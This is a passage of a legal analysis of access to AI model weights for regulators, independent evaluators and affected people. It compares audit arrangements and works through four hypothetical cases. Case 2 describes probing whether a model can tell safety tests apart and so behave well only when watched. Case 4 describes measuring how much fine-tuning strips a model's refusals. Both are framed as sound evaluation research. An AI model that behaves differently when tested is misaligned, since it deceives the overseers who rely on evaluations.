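| Developer runs the code | Very little, if only scores come out | Not outside the developer | Mostly the developer's own processing; scores rarely identify anyone | Probably not |
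| Secure enclave | Very little, if only scores come out | Yes, inside the enclave | Still processing, and a transfer if an enclave outside the EU receives the weights | Depends on where the enclave is and who could decrypt the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very little | Not outside the developer | Mostly the developer's own processing | Probably not |

A London evaluator who wants to study activations from a model in California has to deal with secrecy and export control. If the developer ran the test and returned the scores, both problems would largely disappear, but the evaluator would have less reason to believe the scores.

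Combining arrangements often works better than choosing one. The evaluator could have the developer run most of the tests, then send one person to repeat a random tenth of them at the developer's premises. If the main worry is export control, that person should be an American citizen or permanent resident.

### Security terms worth accepting

Hurel and colleagues listed security measures with help from 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies. Google supported the project, and the authors call their risk ratings indicative. Much of the list is ordinary computer security, such as hardware login keys, accounts that expire automatically and access limited to the task. An evaluator should accept these measures readily, and a group that already uses them will find it easier to get access.

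Other measures on the list can damage an audit if the contract words them too broadly:

- **Session logs.** The developer can review what the evaluator did, which helps to catch theft but also reveals what the evaluator is looking for. The two sides could agree that only the security team reads the logs until the report is finished.
- **Destruction of data.** The evaluator needs evidence to defend its findings. It could delete the activations, which are bulky and sensitive, and keep the scores and the transcripts that support its conclusions.
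- **A ban on collecting answers in bulk.** This aims to stop competitors from imitating the model, but a good evaluation may also need thousands of answers. The contract should ban training on them, not storing them.
- **Non-compete clauses.** *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators who work for several companies can carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. But they also need those other clients, or they will depend on a single developer for their income. A promise not to build a competing model should be enough.

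## Four worked cases in which several categories apply

Most requests for access involve several legal categories at once, and the order in which the person seeking access deals with them can decide the result. The four cases below are hypothetical and apply the law as of December 2026.

### Hypothetical case 1: Brussels orders what Washington forbids

A Californian developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion keeps the weights of a closed model on American servers. The European Commission suspects that the model hides some of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and orders the developer to let the Commission's evaluators inspect the weights, read activations and fine-tune the model within 30 days. Two weeks earlier, the developer received a letter from BIS, the US export control agency, requiring a licence before any foreign person receives or inspects the weights.

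Something similar nearly happened in June 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later because of the American directive. The offer was voluntary, so nobody had to decide which law took precedence.

In the hypothetical case, the two sides should proceed as follows:

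1. The developer applies for a licence as soon as the order arrives, and sends the Commission proof of the application and of the licence requirement.
2. It asks for a longer deadline and gives the pending licence as its reason.
3. The Commission separates the tests that need direct access from those that don't. The developer's staff can fine-tune the model with the evaluators' program and return only scores, which probably needs no licence.
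4. If BIS refuses the licence, the Commission decides whether the scores are enough, whether an American expert could do the rest, or whether to start proceedings for a fine.

The developer will refuse direct access, arguing that American law forbids it. EU courts have been unsympathetic to that kind of argument. In 2024 the Commission raided the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded access to employees' mailboxes stored in China. The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand. According to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), they argued that they could not open the mailboxes and that Chinese law, including criminal law, prohibited access.

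The court's president rejected the request. According to Freshfields, the president reasoned that EU law applies to conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, so the Commission's investigative powers extend to servers outside the EU. Otherwise, companies could avoid scrutiny by storing their data abroad. DLA Piper (2024) reports that the court also found the subsidiaries' account of Chinese law "extremely laconic". Conflict of Laws' *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* adds that EU law offers no defence to a company whose own government forbids it to comply.

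The Nuctech order has limits as a precedent. It concerned a temporary suspension under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, although Junck, Simon and colleagues expect it to affect other kinds of EU enforcement. VBB (2026), a law firm involved in the main case, says the central questions there are whether the mailboxes were "accessible" to the subsidiaries and whether the demand complied with international law. Anyone relying on the order would need to check how the court has answered them. A developer could hardly claim that it cannot open its own weights, but a letter addressed to it by name would let it explain the American ban much better than Nuctech explained the Chinese one.

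Such a conflict can escalate, as the Nuctech dispute did when China's justice ministry later forbade any organisation or individual to carry out the Commission's demand or help with it. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* suggests that companies in this position may have to seek an exemption at home or risk penalties in both jurisdictions. Seeking an exemption is also the best course for the developer here.

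American courts take a similar view of foreign bans. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an American court could demand documents even though a French law prohibited handing them over, but that judges should consider both countries' interests. A company's efforts to comply can reduce the penalty. In *Rogers* (1958), the Court decided that a Swiss company should not lose its whole case for failing to produce bank records, because Swiss law prohibited their release and the company had tried hard to get permission. But neither ruling would help a developer that gave the Commission its weights without a licence. An American court would be applying its own country's ban, and would be unlikely to excuse a breach because the Commission had demanded the weights.

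The penalties on the two sides are difficult to compare:

| | Refusing the Commission | Giving access without a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more |
| Criminal penalty | None under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison |
| Effect on the business | The Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn in the EU | BIS can deny the company export privileges |

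The American figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Penalties*. The civil maximum dates from January 2025, and the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still listed it in August 2026. If BIS treated access by five foreign evaluators as five violations, the fixed maximum would total about $1.9 million, roughly 1/800 of the European fine.

The alternative maximum could be much higher. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, which Mondaq's *BIS’s 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) says was twice the value of its unlawful exports. It is unclear how BIS would value an inspection for which the Commission pays nothing. If it used the model's training cost, the American maximum would exceed the European one for any model that cost more than $750 million to train. CSIS's *Trump Administration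 Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise the fines further.

Even so, the fines probably wouldn't decide the matter, because most developers would rather risk an EU fine than the imprisonment of their employees in the United States. The US criminal penalties apply to wilful violations, and a manager who had read the BIS letter and still let the evaluators in would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake. BIS can also suspend a company's export privileges for up to 180 days at a time without first giving it a hearing.

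Holding the inspection in California would not resolve the conflict by itself. Showing the weights to a French official there would still be a release to a foreign person. The Commission would also need American consent to use its official powers on American soil, and a government willing to consent could grant the licence instead. An inspection by an independent expert who is an American citizen or permanent resident could work if the developer agreed and the expert sent only scores to Brussels. The rules on appointing experts do not mention nationality.

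The European Commission may still tell the developer to stop logging the evaluators' work, while BIS might grant a licence only if the logging continues. It would be sensible to resolve this conflict before access begins.

The Commission's best reply to the refusal is to point out that the developer must keep the Commission's access free of "technical or other constraints" that materially impede the evaluation, which arguably include a foreign ban, and then to ask for every test the ban does not cover. The Commission will probably get scores at first and direct access later, if at all. A large fine seems unlikely if the developer applied promptly and ran every test it lawfully could, because the fine must be proportionate. Waiting may also help both sides, since the June controls lasted less than three weeks.

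### Hypothetical case 2: a university team with two foreign members

A team of five at a university in Michigan includes a French postdoctoral researcher and an Indian doctoral student, both on visas. They want to know whether a closed model can distinguish a safety test from an ordinary conversation, because a model with that ability might behave well only during tests. They ask to read the activations of one layer while the model processes 2,000 transcripts, half tests and half conversations written by volunteers. BIS has not sent the developer a letter about this model.

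The team should:

1. Ask the developer in writing whether any licence requirement or government request covers the model.
2. Build the probe on an open model first, so that it has a working program to offer.
3. Ask the developer to run the program and return the probe's accuracy, and request the activations themselves only if that result is hard to interpret.
4. Sign an agreement that keeps the activations confidential but not the findings.

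The third step greatly reduces what the developer has to reveal. For a layer with 10,000 activations, a simple probe has 10,001 numbers and takes up about 20 kilobytes. The team would learn very little about the weights even if it took the trained probe home.

The terms of the agreement matter especially to a university because American export rules exempt the results of research that the team is free to publish. A short review to remove the developer's secrets does not end the exemption, but a right to veto publication could. The exemption also does not cover confidential material that the developer supplies, so the team can discuss its findings with anyone but cannot share the activations as freely.

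The developer's lawyers will probably notice the two foreign members and cite export control. The team's best reply is to ask which rule requires a licence, since closed weights are currently unlisted and no letter covers this model. If the developer has no answer, its real concern is probably secrecy, which the agreement addresses.

A letter would make the argument harder. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers the team some help by noting that, under a 2016 BIS rule, neither a brief look at an item nor merely potential access necessarily releases the technology behind it. One layer's activations also reveal much less than the weights do. But studying activations from 2,000 transcripts is not a brief look, and the essay says direct access to weights is probably a release. The developer would face the penalties if the team's theory were wrong, so it has little reason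 to test it. The team could then leave the activations to its three American members.

Even without a letter, the developer can refuse without giving a reason. It will probably reject a first request for raw activations if it does not know the team. A request to run a finished program is more likely to succeed, especially if the team has already published the results from an open model. If the developer refuses that as well, the team can still publish its open-model study and report which requests the developer refused. This gives a regulator a test that is ready to run, though it leaves the question about the closed model unanswered.

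### Hypothetical case 3: a refused loan

A woman in Madrid applies online for a €6,000 loan, and the bank's AI model refuses her within seconds. The bank rents the model from another company. She suspects that the model favours men, and she wants proof.

She should start with the bank, because it made the decision:

1. She asks for a copy of her data and an explanation of the refusal. The bank normally has a month to reply.
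2. She checks the data. If the bank has the wrong income for her, that may explain the refusal without any bias.
3. She asks whether the result would change if she were a man and every other fact stayed the same.
4. If the answers do not settle the matter, she complains to the data protection authority, or sues for discrimination, and asks for approval rates for men and women with similar finances.

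The answer to the third question could mislead her, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex can still disadvantage women by penalising part-time work or career breaks. Changing only the recorded sex would not reveal this, so she needs figures on many applicants.

Suppose the bank approves 68% of men and 58% of women. In a sample of 50 men and 50 women, this 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, because the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is also about 10 points. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and chance becomes a very poor explanation. The bank could get these figures without the weights, either from records of past decisions or by running test applications.

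The bank will refuse at the fourth step, claiming that the model is its supplier's trade secret and that other applicants' records are private. But approval rates reveal neither the weights nor anyone's identity. If the bank still objects, it can give the disputed material to the authority or the court, as *Dun & Bradstreet* requires in disputes over explanations.

European discrimination law also helps her, because once a claimant shows facts that suggest sex discrimination in a service such as lending, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's file, but that a court could count a complete refusal to provide information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A bank that discloses nothing may therefore weaken its defence.

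She will probably get an explanation and, if the authority or a court takes an interest, the approval rates, but almost certainly not the weights. The rates may not prove discrimination, since the bank could show that a lawful factor such as existing debt explains the gap. If an employee really reviewed her application, she may lose the right to an explanation of an automated decision, but she can still bring the discrimination claim.

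An American applicant is entitled to the main reasons for a refusal but would have to seek the approval rates through discovery in a lawsuit.

### Hypothetical case 4: a researcher downloads open weights

A researcher at a university in Warsaw downloads a model that an American company has published for anyone to use. She wants to find out how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. She does not need the developer's cooperation, but publication has removed only some of the legal obstacles:

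| Obstacle | After publication | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Gone for the weights, though not for unpublished training data or methods | Nothing |
| US export control | Gone for the published file | Keep evidence that anyone could download it |
| Licence terms | Remain | Check the rules on fine-tuning, removing safeguards and sharing |
| Personal data | Remains, unless the model is anonymous | Write a research protocol and keep the model offline |
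| Memorised works | Remain | Rely on the text and data mining exception for research |

The American government has shown little interest in controlling open weights so far. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* cites reports that even the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models leaves out open weights. If that changed, an export letter to the developer still could not remove the copy in Warsaw.

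The exemption for published items covers only material that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, so it may not cover every model described as "open weights". If a licence forbids sharing the file, the government could argue that the file does not count as published. This makes little practical difference while weights are unlisted, but it could matter if BIS listed them again. Someone who downloads a leaked model knowing that it was stolen may also face a trade secret claim.

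The exemption also does not cover a version that a researcher fine-tunes and keeps private. If a colleague in Boston made such a version and emailed it to Warsaw, that would be an export of an unpublished file. It would normally need no licence today, but if the new version is good at something like designing weapons, the colleague should check whether it needs one before sending it.

She should take these steps in order:

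1. Save the licence and the file's checksum on the day of the download, in case the developer changes the terms or someone else uploads an altered copy.
2. Read the licence. Cooley notes that some forbid using the model or its outputs to develop a competitor.
3. Write the protocol, with a legal basis for processing any personal data and a date for deleting the files.
4. Run the tests on an offline machine, and publish the findings but not the altered weights.

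Any refusal is likely to come from her own university. Its lawyers may worry about the names and novels inside the file, and a free download usually comes without any promise from the developer to cover legal claims. Her best reply is to show them the protocol, which keeps the model offline, involves no search for personal details, and limits copying to what the research needs. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, she should ask the developer for written permission before fine-tuning. The developer may be glad to have the results, and if it refuses, she may be able to study the same question on another open model with a permissive licence.

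The audit will probably go ahead, and she is the only access seeker in these four cases likely to hold a full copy of the weights. Her findings will apply only to that version of that model, not to the developer's hosted product or closed models.

### The five categories and the three access seekers

The matrix below applies to closed weights. "Leaves open" means the category neither gives access nor prevents it. The export row assumes that a US licence requirement covers the model. Without one, every cell in that row would be "leaves open".

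| Category | Regulator | Independent evaluator | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | **Conditions:** officials must keep the secret | **Conditions:** needs the developer's consent and a confidentiality agreement | **Conditions:** a court or authority decides who sees what |
| Copyright | **Leaves open:** no inspection power of its own | **Conditions:** a copy may need permission or an exception | **Enables:** an author can seek inspection in a lawsuit |
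| Personal data | **Enables:** data protection authorities can demand access | **Conditions:** needs a legal basis and safeguards | **Enables:** a right to data and explanations, but not to weights |
| Export control | **Blocks:** foreign regulators need a licence, American ones do not | **Blocks:** foreign team members need a licence | **Conditions:** a foreign claimant may need an American expert |
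| Critical infrastructure | **Enables:** security inspections, which seldom reach the model | **Leaves open:** no right of access, but no listed ban | **Leaves open:** secret security reports, but lawsuits can still reach the model |
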